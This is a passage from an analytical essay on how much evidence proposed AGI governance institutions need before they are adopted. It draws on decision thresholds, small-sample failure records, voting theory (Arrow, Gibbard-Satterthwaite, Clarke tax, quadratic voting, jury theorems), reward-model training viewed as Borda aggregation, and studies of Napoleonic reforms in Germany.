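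The forecasts have also moved a lot. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. Building an institution around any one of these dates would be unwise. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of automated AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than that or if it fails when things take longer.

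The two groups are partly timing different things, the development of powerful models and their adoption, and which one matters more depends on the institution. A board that approves releases has to be ready when the model is, even if hospitals and law firms take another fifteen years to reorganise around it. An agency that supervises AI in hospitals would have more time to learn. Both groups recommend intervening rather than leaving institutions to evolve on their own. Kapoor and colleagues want serious reform of existing institutions, and Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. That agreement would be a new institution, so its designers would also need evidence that it works.

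### Deriving the standard from the costs of error

Let *p* be the probability that a design works, meaning that it would govern AGI better than whatever would govern it otherwise. Let *L* be the loss from adopting a bad design and *G* the loss from rejecting a good one. If people adopt the design, their expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *L*. If they reject it, their expected loss is *p* × *G*. Adopting is better when

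(1 − *p*) × *L* < *p* × *G*, which rearranges to *p* > *L* / (*L* + *G*).

Günther (2026), in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, derives the same threshold for criminal trials. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a judge should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. Günther argues that a wrongful conviction is always the worse error, so the threshold never falls below one half. The threshold for adopting an institutional design can be lower. If ordinary company boards are so dangerous that rejecting a good design is nine times as bad as adopting a bad one, the threshold is only 10%.

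The lawyer John Kaplan used this approach in 1968, and critics such as Laurence Tribe objected that it accounted for the harm of wrong verdicts but not for the possibility that right verdicts also differ in value. Designers can avoid this problem by defining *L* as how much worse off people would be under the bad design than without it, and *G* as how much better off they would be under the good design than without it.

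People will still disagree about the numbers. Louis Kaplow's *Burden of Proof* ridicules setting a threshold by a slogan about ratios. Doctors ask what a treatment does for people who need it and to people who don't, rather than how many healthy patients should suffer side effects to save one sick patient from going untreated. The similar questions for a charter are how much damage a bad board could do and how soon somebody could remove it. A clause that dissolves the board after two years unless the legislature renews it would make *L* smaller, so the designer would need less evidence.

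### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that one proposed design in ten works, and that 90% of designs that work pass a certain trial, as do 30% of those that don't. A pass is then three times as likely if the design works, so each pass triples the odds that it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* multiplies odds in the same way to combine a DNA match with a match in colour between the defendant's hair and hair from the scene.

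The odds start at 1 to 9, a probability of 10%. One pass raises the probability to 25%, two raise it to 50%, three to 75% and four to 90%. If *L* is nine times *G*, the threshold is 90% and the design needs four independent passes. If *L* equals *G*, the threshold is 50% and two are enough. (In both cases the design lands exactly on the threshold, where adopting and rejecting cost the same, and the example settles ties in the design's favour.)

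A failure changes the odds that a design is good more than a pass does. The trial fails 10% of good designs and 70% of bad ones, so each failure divides those odds by seven. A design with four passes and one failure has a 56% chance of being good. Anyone judging a charter therefore needs to know about every trial its drafters ran, including the failures.

The starting figure of 10% is the easiest part to dispute, since nobody knows what share of AGI charters would work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a proposal that expert witnesses should show how their conclusions would change with different starting probabilities. Here is how many passes the design would need as the starting figure changes.

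| Starting probability that the design works | *L* equals *G* | *L* is 9 times *G* | *L* is 99 times *G* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| 10% | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| 50% | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Doubt that a design will work can be enough to put the burden of proof on its designer. If adopting a design that fails is as bad as rejecting one that works, someone who gives the design a 50% chance of working has no reason to demand a trial first. Someone who gives it a 10% chance does need evidence from the designer.

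People who use a 90% threshold may reject more or fewer than nine good designs for every bad one they adopt. *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (2018) corrects the common mistake in criminal law of reading the threshold as a ratio of errors. In the example, 100 of the 1,000 designs are good. About 66 of the good designs and about 7 of the 900 bad ones pass all four trials. People who insisted on four passes would therefore reject about 34 good designs and adopt about 7 bad ones, a ratio of roughly five to one.

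### Trials that share a weakness

The calculation works only if the trials are independent, meaning that a bad design that passes one is no more likely than other bad designs to pass the next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two security cameras pointing at the same spot. If the first films a passer-by who looks like the defendant, the second will probably film the same person, so its recording adds almost no further evidence.

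Low stakes can have the same effect on trials of an institution. Suppose that 30% of bad designs work well when little money is involved but break down when a lot is. These designs pass every low-stakes trial, and the other bad designs fail every one. Suppose that 90% of good designs pass every trial and the rest fail every one. If 100 out of 1,000 designs are good, 90 good designs and 270 bad ones pass the first trial, and the same designs pass the next three. After four passes, the probability that a design is good is still 25%. Four independent trials with the same pass rates would have raised it to 90%.

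A company could easily produce a record like this without meaning to deceive anyone. Its safety board might review four minor models, ask for changes to two of them and get its way each time. Nobody would yet know what the board would do about a model worth $50 billion to the shareholders. To learn more from another trial, the company would have to change whatever the earlier trials had in common, for example by raising the stakes or bringing in people who want the board to fail.

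### What a short record can show

Drafters may prefer to point to a board's clean record in operation. Drug regulators face a similar problem with side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the rule of three, which they use in such cases. If a harm never occurred among *n* patients, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/*n*.

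The rule applies to institutions if we count years instead of patients. With a failure rate of *r* per year, the chance of *n* years without a failure is (1 − *r*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *r* gives about 3/*n*. If the true rate were higher than that, a run that long without a failure would happen less than 5% of the time. Showing at 95% confidence that the rate is under 1% a year therefore takes about 300 institution-years without a failure, such as 30 similar boards serving for ten years each. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives a formula that allows other confidence levels, and at 90% the requirement falls only to about 230 institution-years.

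The 3/*n* shortcut is too crude for very small samples, but the exact calculation is simple. Five years without a failure show only that a single board's failure rate is probably below 45% a year. Even very old institutions can't establish a very low failure rate this way. The United States has gone 237 years under its Constitution without a military coup, which puts the upper limit at about 1.3% a year. A rate of 1% a year isn't especially safe, because it means a 26% chance of at least one failure over 30 years.

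These figures rest on several assumptions:

- The failure rate stays the same from year to year, and one year's result doesn't affect the next.
- Somebody notices every failure.
- The institutions in the sample are alike and don't all fail from the same cause.
- The sample includes institutions that closed or collapsed, as well as the survivors.

A record with no known failures may be weak evidence that an AGI board works. The models it oversees grow more powerful, so five years without a failure while models are weak may reveal little about the sixth. Capture is also hard to see from outside, because a captured board still meets and publishes minutes. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before treating a count of zero as reassuring.

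The 45% is an upper limit, and the board may be far safer, but a lower estimate would need evidence beyond the five-year record. If the forecasts for 2027 are right, an AGI charter written today will have a record of about a year when it matters most. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, some institutions will have longer records, but they are unlikely to reach 300 institution-years. Either way, designers will need a faster source of evidence than an institution's track record.

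### A ladder of evidence

The kinds of evidence below run roughly from the cheapest to the hardest to get.

1. The design is consistent on paper. Its rules don't contradict one another, and no theorem rules out what its drafters promise. A design that fails here needs rewriting, but passing proves little, because a good lawyer can write a consistent charter for a terrible institution.
2. It works in the laboratory. Volunteers play the directors for small payments, and researchers check whether they understand the rules and decide as the drafters predicted.
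3. It works in the field, where the members have real jobs and interests and the cases are messier. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* gives a warning from medicine: a tool for predicting sepsis did well in internal validation and then failed in hospitals.
4. It withstands attack at high stakes. People with a lot to gain try to bribe, mislead or replace the members, or find a loophole, and they don't succeed.
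5. It outlasts its founders. People who neither wrote the rules nor owe their jobs to those who did still follow them when it is costly.
6. It works when moved elsewhere. Another company or country copies the rules and gets similar results, which makes it less likely that the original succeeded only because of unusual people or local customs.

Each step tests for a weakness that the earlier ones can miss, so passing a new step usually adds more evidence than passing the same one again. Attacks can be especially informative. Suppose, again as an illustration, that 90% of good designs survive a serious attack but only 5% of bad ones do. Surviving one attack then multiplies the odds that a design is good by 18 and raises the probability from 10% to 67%, almost as much as three of the ordinary trials would.

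Testing an institution by attacking it also takes much less time than waiting for its founders to retire. A company could hire outsiders to spend three months trying to corrupt or deceive its board, then publish the results. To avoid running another low-stakes trial, the company would have to offer rewards large enough to make the attackers try as hard as a real opponent would, and the directors would have to face real temptations.

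## Checking a proposed rule against the theorems of collective choice

The first step in testing a design is to check it on paper. For a voting rule this is quick, because economists and mathematicians have already proved that no rule can satisfy certain combinations of conditions.

### A vote that no option wins

Suppose an international body must choose whether to pause AGI development, license it, or race to finish first. Its members form three blocs of equal size.

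| Bloc | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pause | License | Race |
| 2 | License | Race | Pause |
| 3 | Race | Pause | License |

The first bloc is cautious, and the second wants AGI soon but would like rules. The third wants either to win the race or to stop it, because its members think licensing would slow them down while outsiders carried on.

If the body votes on the options in pairs, blocs 1 and 3 prefer pausing to licensing, blocs 1 and 2 prefer licensing to racing, and blocs 2 and 3 prefer racing to pausing. Each option therefore loses to another by two to one, so whatever the body chooses, two-thirds of its members would agree on an option they prefer. Condorcet described this kind of cycle in 1785. It can occur even when, as here, each bloc ranks the options consistently.

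The person who sets the agenda can then pick the winner by keeping the favoured option out until the final vote. A chair who wants a pause first puts licensing against racing. Licensing wins, then loses to pausing. A chair who wants licensing starts with pausing against racing, and one who wants to race starts with pausing against licensing. Whichever option wins, the minutes will record two fair votes and a two-thirds majority for the result.

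### Arrow's theorem

Majority voting in pairs is only one rule, and another might avoid the cycle. Kenneth Arrow, who was then a graduate student in economics, asked which rules could turn every member's ranking of the options into a single ranking for the group. He set five conditions:

- **Any opinions.** The rule works however the members rank the options.
- **A proper ranking.** The result runs from best to worst, perhaps with ties, and never goes round in a cycle.
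- **Unanimity.** If every member prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- **Independence.** The group's ranking of two options depends only on how members rank those two, and not on what they think of a third.
- **No dictator.** No single member's preferences always become the group's preferences regardless of what the others want.

In 1951 Arrow proved that when two or more people rank three or more options, no rule for combining their rankings meets all five of these conditions: it works for any set of individual rankings; it produces a collective ranking without cycles; it ranks one option above another whenever everyone does; its ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two; and no single person's preferences always decide the result. Majority voting in pairs meets every condition except the second, because majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to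 A.

Some of the conditions are open to dispute, even though they sound mild. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two men who both prefer to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning. Two AI companies could both prefer a race for the same reason, and a rule that followed their unanimous preference would choose the race on the basis of mistaken beliefs.

Independence is the condition that practical voting rules most often break. Under the Borda count, a candidate earns points according to its place in each voter's ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives an example with three voters and four candidates, who earn four points for first place down to one for last. The first voter ranks them A, B, C, D, and the other two rank them B, A, C, D, so B wins by 11 points to 10. If the first voter moves B to the bottom, B falls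 to 9 points and A wins with 10, although all three voters still rank A and B in the same order.

Whether this is a fault depends on what we can learn from the third option. In the American presidential election of 2000, independence would have required the public's ranking of George W. Bush and Al Gore not to depend on what voters thought of Ralph Nader. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that Nader was on the ballot and therefore hardly irrelevant. Giving up independence doesn't help the three blocs, however, because pausing, licensing and racing tie under the Borda count.

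### Rules that nobody can game

If the first voter in the Borda example really ranks B second, they can get their favourite elected by pretending to rank B last. When his scheme was criticised for allowing this, Borda is said to have replied indignantly that it was meant for honest people.

Economists call a rule incentive compatible if each participant does best by reporting truthfully. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved that voting rules can rarely have this property. Their theorem is about rules that choose a winner instead of a full ranking, and it also has five conditions:

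- Members may rank the options in any way.
- At least three of the options are capable of winning.
- The rule always picks exactly one winner.
- No member is a dictator, whose favourite among those options wins whatever the others report.
- No member can ever get a result they prefer by reporting a false ranking.

No rule meets all five. The three blocs illustrate the problem. Suppose the chair who wants a pause puts licensing against racing first. If everyone votes honestly, the body ends up pausing, which is bloc 2's last choice. Bloc 2 can instead vote for racing in the first round, although it prefers licensing. Racing then wins that round and beats pausing in the next, so bloc 2 gets its second choice instead of its last.

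In a large electorate, voters seldom know enough about one another to work out which false ballot would help them, and under some rules finding the best one is hard even with a computer. A board is much less protected. Five directors who have worked together for years can guess each other's rankings, and three options can be ranked in only six ways, so a director can check every possible ballot by hand.

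Drafters could remove any incentive to lie about preferences by having the body draw one member's ballot at random and adopt its first choice. Gibbard thought that this left too much to chance, and few governments would accept it for AGI.

Neither theorem applies to a choice between two options. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only rule for such a choice that gives a result for every combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and lets one changed vote break a tie. Even if release requires four votes out of five, a director who simply wants or opposes it has no reason to misreport that preference.

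But somebody has to reduce the choice to two options. In the earlier example of a board of five, a limited release would have beaten both a full release and holding the model back. If the chief executive's motion offers only full release or nothing, the board holds the model back by three votes to two and never votes on a limited release. So even a charter with an excellent yes-or-no voting rule needs a rule about who may propose and amend motions.

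### Options that lie on a line

Arrow required a rule to work for any set of preferences, but people's preferences often follow a pattern. Suppose the board is deciding how long to delay a model, and its directors favour 0, 3, 6, 12 and 24 months. Each director likes a delay less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that when preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, the middle favourite beats every other option in a pairwise vote. Here the middle favourite is six months, which beats twelve months with the votes of the directors who favour 0, 3 and 6, and beats three months with the votes of those who favour 6, 12 and 24.

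If the charter adopts the middle figure, directors gain nothing by lying either. The director who wants 24 months could demand 60, but the middle figure would still be six. That director could change the result by naming a figure below six, but that would only shorten the delay.

Black's result does not apply to the three blocs. A person with single-peaked preferences never ranks the middle option last, but each of the three policies is some bloc's last choice, so no ordering of the policies on a line makes every bloc's preferences single-peaked. On the natural line from pausing through licensing to racing, the exception is bloc 3, which ranks licensing last.

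Discussion may bring people's preferences closer to fitting along a single line by helping them agree on what the disagreement is about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites experiments in which researchers recorded people's preferences before and after organised deliberation. The results fit this idea, but the evidence is still limited. Drafters could also choose questions whose answers are easier to place along a line. "How many months?" is more likely to have a middle answer than "Which of these three policies?"

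### Scores and grades

Arrow let members report rankings but not how strongly they felt, because he thought comparing one person's strength of feeling with another's made no sense. The economist Amartya Sen showed that the impossibility disappears if such comparisons do make sense. The blocs could report how strongly they feel by, for example, scoring each policy from 0 to 10.

| | Pause | License | Race |
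|---|---|---|---|
| Bloc 1 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Bloc 2 | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Bloc 3 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 14 | 18 | 13 |
| Middle score | 4 | 8 | 3 |

Licensing now wins, whether the body adds up each option's scores or takes their median. The rankings still form a cycle, but the scores show that bloc 1 likes licensing almost as much as pausing, while blocs 2 and 3 care much less for their second choices.

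Bloc 3 can change this result by exaggerating. If it raises its score for pausing from 4 to 10, pausing has a total of 20 and a middle score of 10, and wins by either method. Bloc 3 then gets its second choice instead of its last. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki, who proposed electing candidates by their middle grades, proved that members have no reason to exaggerate if they care only about the grade each option receives. When the grades are used to pick a winner, members again have a reason to exaggerate.

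Scores must also mean the same thing to everyone. If one government gives a 10 to any option it can accept, while another gives a 10 only to a perfect one, adding their scores would mostly favour the options the first government likes. Despite these problems, Arrow came to view the idea more favourably. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a 2012 interview in which he described grading as a possibility that his theorem left out.

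### Making members pay for their influence

If exaggeration costs money, members have a reason to avoid it. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that designs rules under which self-interested people with private information produce a chosen outcome. The Clarke tax is one of its best-known rules. Each member reports what a project is worth to them in money, and the project goes ahead if the total is above zero. A member whose report changes the result then pays a tax equal to what the change costs everybody else.

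Suppose three companies are considering a shared laboratory for testing models. It is worth $30 million to the first and $20 million to the second, but the third would lose $40 million because it would have to reveal trade secrets. The total is $10 million, so the project passes.

| Company | Value ($ million) | Total for the other two | Result without this company | Tax ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
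| First | +30 | −20 | Fails | 20 |
| Second | +20 | −10 | Fails | 10 |
| Third | −40 | +50 | Passes | 0 |

None of the companies can do better than report its true value. The first company pays a tax of 20 and comes out 10 ahead. Its tax depends only on the other companies' reports, so it would pay 20 whether it claimed a value of 30 or 3,000. If it claimed less than 20, the project would fail and it would lose that gain. The third company could block the project by claiming a loss of more than 50, but it would then owe 50 to avoid a loss of 40.

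This holds only while the companies act separately. Suppose the first two value the laboratory at 15 each and the third would still lose 40. The true total is −10, so the project should fail. But if the first two agree to report +100 each, the reported total is +160 and the project passes. Neither pays any tax, because if you remove either report, the other's 100 still outweighs the third company's 40. The pair gain 30 between them, and the third company loses 40. If only one of them had lied, it would have paid a tax of 25 for something worth 15. So the Clarke tax deters a company from lying alone but doesn't stop two from colluding, and there are few enough leading AI companies for them to arrange this easily.

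The tax has other drawbacks even among honest strangers. The $30 million it raises in the first example has to leave the group, because companies that expected to get the money back might distort their reports. Measuring everything in money also favours richer members. The nurse in Nairobi, for example, could report only what she was able to pay.

Quadratic voting, which Glen Weyl helped to develop, uses a simpler price list. Members buy votes, and *v* votes cost *v*². The first vote costs 1, the second another 3 and the third another 5. Members stop buying when the next vote costs more than it is worth to them, so somebody who cares twice as much buys about twice as many.

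If the members' values are again +30, +20 and −40, and each member thinks that one more vote has a one-in-five chance of changing the result, an extra vote is worth 6, 4 and 8 to them. They buy three, two and four votes, and the project passes five to four. If the first two members stood to gain only 10 each, they would buy one vote each and lose four to two. Under ordinary majority rule they would win, even though the third member's loss would be twice their combined gain.

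The rising price applies to each voter, so the scheme depends on knowing who the voters are. Ten votes cost one person 100. If that person can register under ten identities, each can buy a single vote, and the ten votes cost only 10. Ten willing employees could each buy a vote for the same total. A parliament can usually count its members, but an organisation whose members are anonymous blockchain wallets may not know how many people hold them.

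### When there is a right answer

The rules so far combine preferences. If members are instead judging a fact, such as whether a model's safeguards work, Condorcet's reasoning about the board of five extends to panels of any size. His jury theorem assumes that members are equally likely to be right, are right more often than not, and err independently. Under these conditions, the probability that the majority is right approaches 100% as the panel grows. If 101 members are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

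If the 101 seats instead go to copies of one AI model that is also right 60% of the time, and the copies all give the same answer, the majority is right no more often than a single copy. Dividing the seats about equally among three different models with that accuracy would raise the figure to only 65%, the same as for three people, and only if the models err independently. They probably wouldn't, since companies train their models on much of the same text.

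People also share sources of error. A secret ballot stops members from copying one another, but it doesn't make their votes independent, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains. Two jurors who never speak can still believe the same lying witness. Suppose that in 80% of cases the evidence is straightforward and each member is right 70% of the time. In the other 20% the evidence is misleading and each is right only 20% of the time. Each member is then right 60% of the time overall. A majority vote of 101 members will get nearly all the straightforward cases right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong, so it will be right about 80% of the time, and adding another thousand members would hardly change that.

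The philosopher Franz Dietrich argues that nobody can have good evidence for both of Condorcet's assumptions at once. Independence is plausible only among cases where the members face the same evidence and the same influences, and in some of those cases most members will be wrong. Drafters who appeal to the wisdom of a large panel should therefore be able to explain what could mislead all its members at once. They could, for example, give some members their own budget for testing models, so that one faulty safety report can't mislead the whole panel.

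A panel can also contradict itself, as the board of five did when majorities accepted both conditions of release but rejected the release. This is called the discursive dilemma, and a charter has to specify whether the votes on the conditions or the vote on release decides the outcome. If the votes on the conditions decide, a director who trusts the safeguards but doubts that the company could withdraw the model has a reason to vote falsely that the safeguards fail, because that would stop the release. If only the vote on release counts, four directors can refuse without agreeing on a reason, and the company won't know what to fix.

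### AI training as an election

AI companies already run something like an election when they train a chatbot on human ratings. Raters compare pairs of answers, and the company uses their choices to fit a reward model, which scores every answer. The company then adjusts the chatbot towards answers that score well. The usual reward model assumes that the chance of a rater preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that this treats disagreement between raters as noise around a shared opinion. If the raters want different things, fitting the scores amounts to combining their preferences with a voting rule that nobody chose.

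That rule is the Borda count if the company has unlimited comparisons and can give each answer any score. When the scores fit the data as well as possible, each answer's predicted share of wins against a randomly chosen rival equals its actual share. Because a higher score always means a higher predicted share, the scores rank the answers by how often they win, as Borda points would.

If 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A, then A beats each of the others by 60 to 40. But B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, so it gets the highest score, averaging 70% to A's 60%. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) counts this among the known faults that training inherits from Borda, since an answer that beats every rival head-to-head can still lose. Calling it a fault is debatable here, because B is the only answer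 nobody ranks last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broad acceptability, and mention the old complaint that this rewards blandness.

The result is more worrying if C is just a slightly worse paraphrase of B. Without C, A beats B by 60 to 40. Once the company adds C to the comparisons, B wins, although no rater has changed their mind. An engineer who samples many versions of one answer may thus be setting the agenda without knowing it. Many developers also replace the ratings for each pair with the majority's choice before they fit the scores. That step, which probably seemed like routine data cleaning, puts A back in first place because A wins both its contests.

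Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much users could lose. A training method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best average value any model could give its users to the average value the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that users might get half of what was possible.

Some distortion is unavoidable, for a reason Sen would recognise. Suppose 20% of users value one answer at 1 and all the others at 0, while the remaining 80% value that answer at 0 and the others at 0.1. Suppose also that people choose somewhat randomly, more so when they care little, and that a user choosing between a perfect answer and a worthless one picks the perfect one 99.3% of the time. The 80% then vote against the minority's favourite only about 62% of the time, so the two groups cancel out and every comparison comes out roughly even. Yet the minority's favourite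 gives users an average value of 0.2, and the other answers give 0.08. If each user supplies only one comparison, no method can identify the more valuable answer.

The general formula for the unavoidable distortion is (*β*/2) × (1 + e^−*β*)/(1 − e^−*β*), where a higher *β* means that users choose less randomly. In the example, *β* is 5, so the distortion is about 2.5. A newer method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves this minimum. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats more than half the time. Standard training has a worst case somewhere between 2.5 and 6.4 at the same *β* if the company doesn't restrict how far training can move the chatbot from its starting point. Companies normally do restrict this, and the worst case for standard training then grows exponentially with *β* and is unbounded for some ways of choosing the pairs.

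These are worst cases in a mathematical model. They don't show how badly any actual chatbot serves its users, but they give a company reason to check which pairs its raters see. Gölz and colleagues add that Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models, fits the same kind of scores to users' votes, so the top-ranked model may not be the most useful on average.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) traces Nash learning to a voting rule too, the maximal lotteries that Peter Fishburn described in 1984. With the three blocs, this rule would pause, license or race with a probability of one-third each. A chatbot can vary its answers like that from one conversation to the next, but a treaty body can follow only one policy on AGI at a time.

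Other researchers are trying to make the reward model satisfy conditions like Arrow's. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm, for simple reward models, that can handle cycles. It still sometimes overrides unanimous raters and consistent majorities, but less often than the standard method does.

### How much the theorems rule out

Arrow's theorem shows that every rule goes wrong for some combination of opinions. William Riker, a political scientist, took it as proof that government by the will of the people is impossible. Sen took it to show that rankings alone contain too little information for a good collective decision, which is closer to what Arrow proved. A rule may not go wrong often, however. Three blocs can rank three options without ties in 216 ways, and only 12 produce a cycle. In a large electorate where every ranking was equally likely,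 the share would be about 9%, and it would rise with the number of options. Real opinions usually have more of a pattern, which can make cycles much rarer.

Drafters of a charter can't truthfully promise that its voting rule will turn any set of opinions into a consistent ranking while meeting Arrow's other conditions. If the body picks one winner from three or more options and its members may hold any opinions, drafters also can't promise that members will never gain by misreporting them. A reviewer should ask drafters who make either promise which condition they have given up. Good answers include "we only vote on the number of months" and "we only vote yes or no, and any two directors can propose an amendment". If the answer relies on payments or purchased votes, the drafters should also explain how the body will detect collusion and false identities.

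The theorems take the list of voters as given, so they don't settle who should have a vote. If three generals set the length of a curfew by taking the middle of their three proposals, their rule produces no cycles, has no dictator among the three and gives none of them a reason to lie, but the people under the curfew have no vote.

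## What history shows about institutions built to a plan

A theorem can show that a voting rule won't do what its drafters promise, but not whether generals would obey the rule once it went against them. Evidence about that has to come from institutions people have lived under. The cases historians can study aren't a fair sample of what people have planned, because a charter that collapsed within a month leaves few records and a draft that nobody adopted may leave none. So before relying on a historical study's findings, it helps to know how its cases were chosen.

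### French reforms in Germany

From the 1790s, the armies of revolutionary France and then of Napoleon took over much of western and northern Germany. They abolished the guilds that decided who could practise a trade, attacked what remained of feudal landholding, and brought in a civil code that made nobles and commoners equal before the law. In *The Consequences of Radical Reform*, Acemoglu, Cantoni and colleagues (2011) used these reforms to test the view, which they attribute to Hayek, that institutions have to evolve and can't be designed.

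They chose their cases by geography and available records, not by outcome. The French ruled eight of the 19 German territories for between three and 19 years. Five more west of the river Elbe escaped French rule, as did six to the east, where landlords had much more power over peasants. Good income figures don't exist for the period, so the study measures prosperity by the percentage of people living in towns of more than 5,000. The averages for the territories west of the Elbe are below.

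| Year | Occupied territories | Unoccupied territories | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1750 | 8.1 | 7.7 | 0.4 |
| 1800 | 11.8 | 8.5 | 3.3 |
| 1850 | 15.0 | 12.4 | 2.6 |
| 1875 | 28.7 | 22.2 | 6.5 |
| 1900 | 43.6 | 35.6 | 8.0 |

The gap widened after 1850, when industry spread across the continent. After allowing for lasting differences between territories, the main estimate is that 19 years of French rule added about 12 percentage points to urbanisation by 1900. This estimate is shaky. If French rule had made no difference, chance would still produce differences as large as those after 1800 about 5% of the time when larger territories are given more weight, and 46% of the time when all are weighted equally. Another reason for caution is that about two-fifths of the final gap in the table already existed in 1800, when the French had reached only two of the eight territories.

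Comparing occupied with unoccupied land also understates what reform might have done, because some unoccupied states reformed too, as Prussia did after Napoleon defeated it. Acemoglu and his co-authors therefore built an index that averages how many years four reforms had been in force: the civil code, the end of serfdom, the change in landholding and the abolition of guilds. In Brunswick by 1850 these had been in force for 6, 26, 25 and 7 years, so its index was 16.

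Comparing the index with urbanisation wouldn't show that reform caused growth, since a state might reform because it was already growing. The study therefore used instrumental variables, a method that here uses only the variation in reform that French occupation predicts. This works if the French didn't pick places for their economic prospects, and if occupation affected later growth only through the reforms. The first condition is plausible, because the French mainly wanted a buffer against Austria and Prussia and hoped to export their revolution. The study estimated that each extra year on the index added about 0.29 percentage points to urbanisation. By 1900 the occupied territories were about 18 years ahead on the index, so reform would account for roughly five of the eight percentage points in the urbanisation gap.

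In the working paper of the same title, Acemoglu, Cantoni and colleagues (2009) concluded that the evidence gives no support to the view that "evolved institutions are inherently superior to those 'designed'". That is a careful claim, but the study mostly compares two kinds of designed reform, those that foreigners imposed early and those that local officials drafted later. Among the unoccupied states, Prussia's officials wrote their own reforms from 1807, and Baden adopted a version of the French code in 1810. If the reforms did make Germany richer, the French achieved this without trying to promote industry.

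### Did the reforms break the old elites?

Many reforms imposed by outsiders come to nothing, but Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that the French reforms may have lasted because they changed so much at once that nobles and guild masters could never fully recover their position. In the Rhineland, people who had gained from the new order fought to keep the French codes after 1815, and Prussia, the new ruler, let them. In Hanover, Brunswick and Hesse-Kassel, the old dynasties returned and reversed most of the reforms. Acemoglu and colleagues admit that they have no evidence for their explanation, and these three territories could equally be examples of a plan failing once the army that imposed it leaves.

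The historian Michael Kopsidis and the economist Daniel Bromley think the whole story is wrong. In *The French revolution and German industrialization* (2015), they drop serfdom from the index because it had practically disappeared from most of western Germany before the French arrived. They then correct 31 of the 57 remaining dates. In Westphalia, for example, the original index treats the civil code as lapsed from 1815 until 1900. They reply that Prussia never restored the old legal order there, so Westphalia had 40 years of equal law by 1850, not five. Corrections like this remove most of the difference between the groups.

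| Territories | Average index in 1850, original dates | Average index in 1850, corrected dates |
|---|---|---|
| Occupied | 32.4 | 32.8 |
| Unoccupied, west of the Elbe | 16.3 | 28.5 |
| Unoccupied, east of the Elbe | 25.1 | 32.0 |

They also dispute that the French broke the old elites. Landlords learned to use the new code to redefine their feudal privileges as ordinary private property, and Napoleon accepted this because he needed the support of nobles. If this is right, the rule's targets turned it to their own use within a few years, as *Against Design* predicts.

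The critics attribute German growth to coal. Three of the 19 territories became major producers by 1900, and the French had occupied two of them. Coal is a serious rival explanation, but not a decisive one. Acemoglu and his co-authors had already tested leaving out the Ruhr, and their estimate barely changed, but that test still included the Rhineland. The critics' model also uses the share of workers in industry to help explain the growth of towns, which is nearly circular because both are signs of industrialisation. They also mistakenly write that only 5% of Germans lived under the French for more than six years, when the populations in their own table give about 14%.

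### Later tests

The small sample may be a worse problem than the dating. Edwards (2021) points out in *Can Institutional Transplants Work?* that the usual way of calculating margins of error assumes many territories, and the main sample has 13. With a method better suited to small samples, 19 years of French rule could have changed urbanisation in 1900 by anything from a 33-point decrease to a 41-point increase. When Edwards also used the corrected dates, what little evidence there was for the reforms disappeared.

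Edwards then examined 447 Prussian counties. French reforms had reached 238 of them, including 204 in the west, where peasants were freer and rural industry was more common even before the French arrived. Once Edwards allowed for these older regional differences, counties with French reforms did no better than the others on wages, taxes or industrial employment. Counties that had nineteen years of reform also did no better than those that had three or six.

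In *The Impact of Institutions on Innovation*, however, Donges, Meier and Silva (2021) found that the German counties the French had occupied longest had more than twice as many patents per head around 1900 as unoccupied ones. Of the French reforms, the civil code and the abolition of the guilds seemed to matter most. One objection is that the French had taken the best places. In response, they note that Prussia asked for Saxony after the Napoleonic Wars because it was so prosperous, but had to accept the Rhineland and Westphalia instead. The Rhineland and Westphalia later became more inventive than Saxony. This evidence is appealing, but it is a single comparison between regions, and the Rhineland already had many workshops in 1800.

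These studies leave it uncertain whether the French reforms helped, but they show little sign of lasting harm. That is enough to reject the claim that designed institutions always fail, but not to justify much more confidence in any particular design.

The delay makes the reforms hard to judge. A reviewer in 1850, 35 years after the French left, would have found a smaller gap than in 1800 and might have called the reforms a failure. Waiting until 1900 would have meant separating their effects from those of coal, railways and a customs union.

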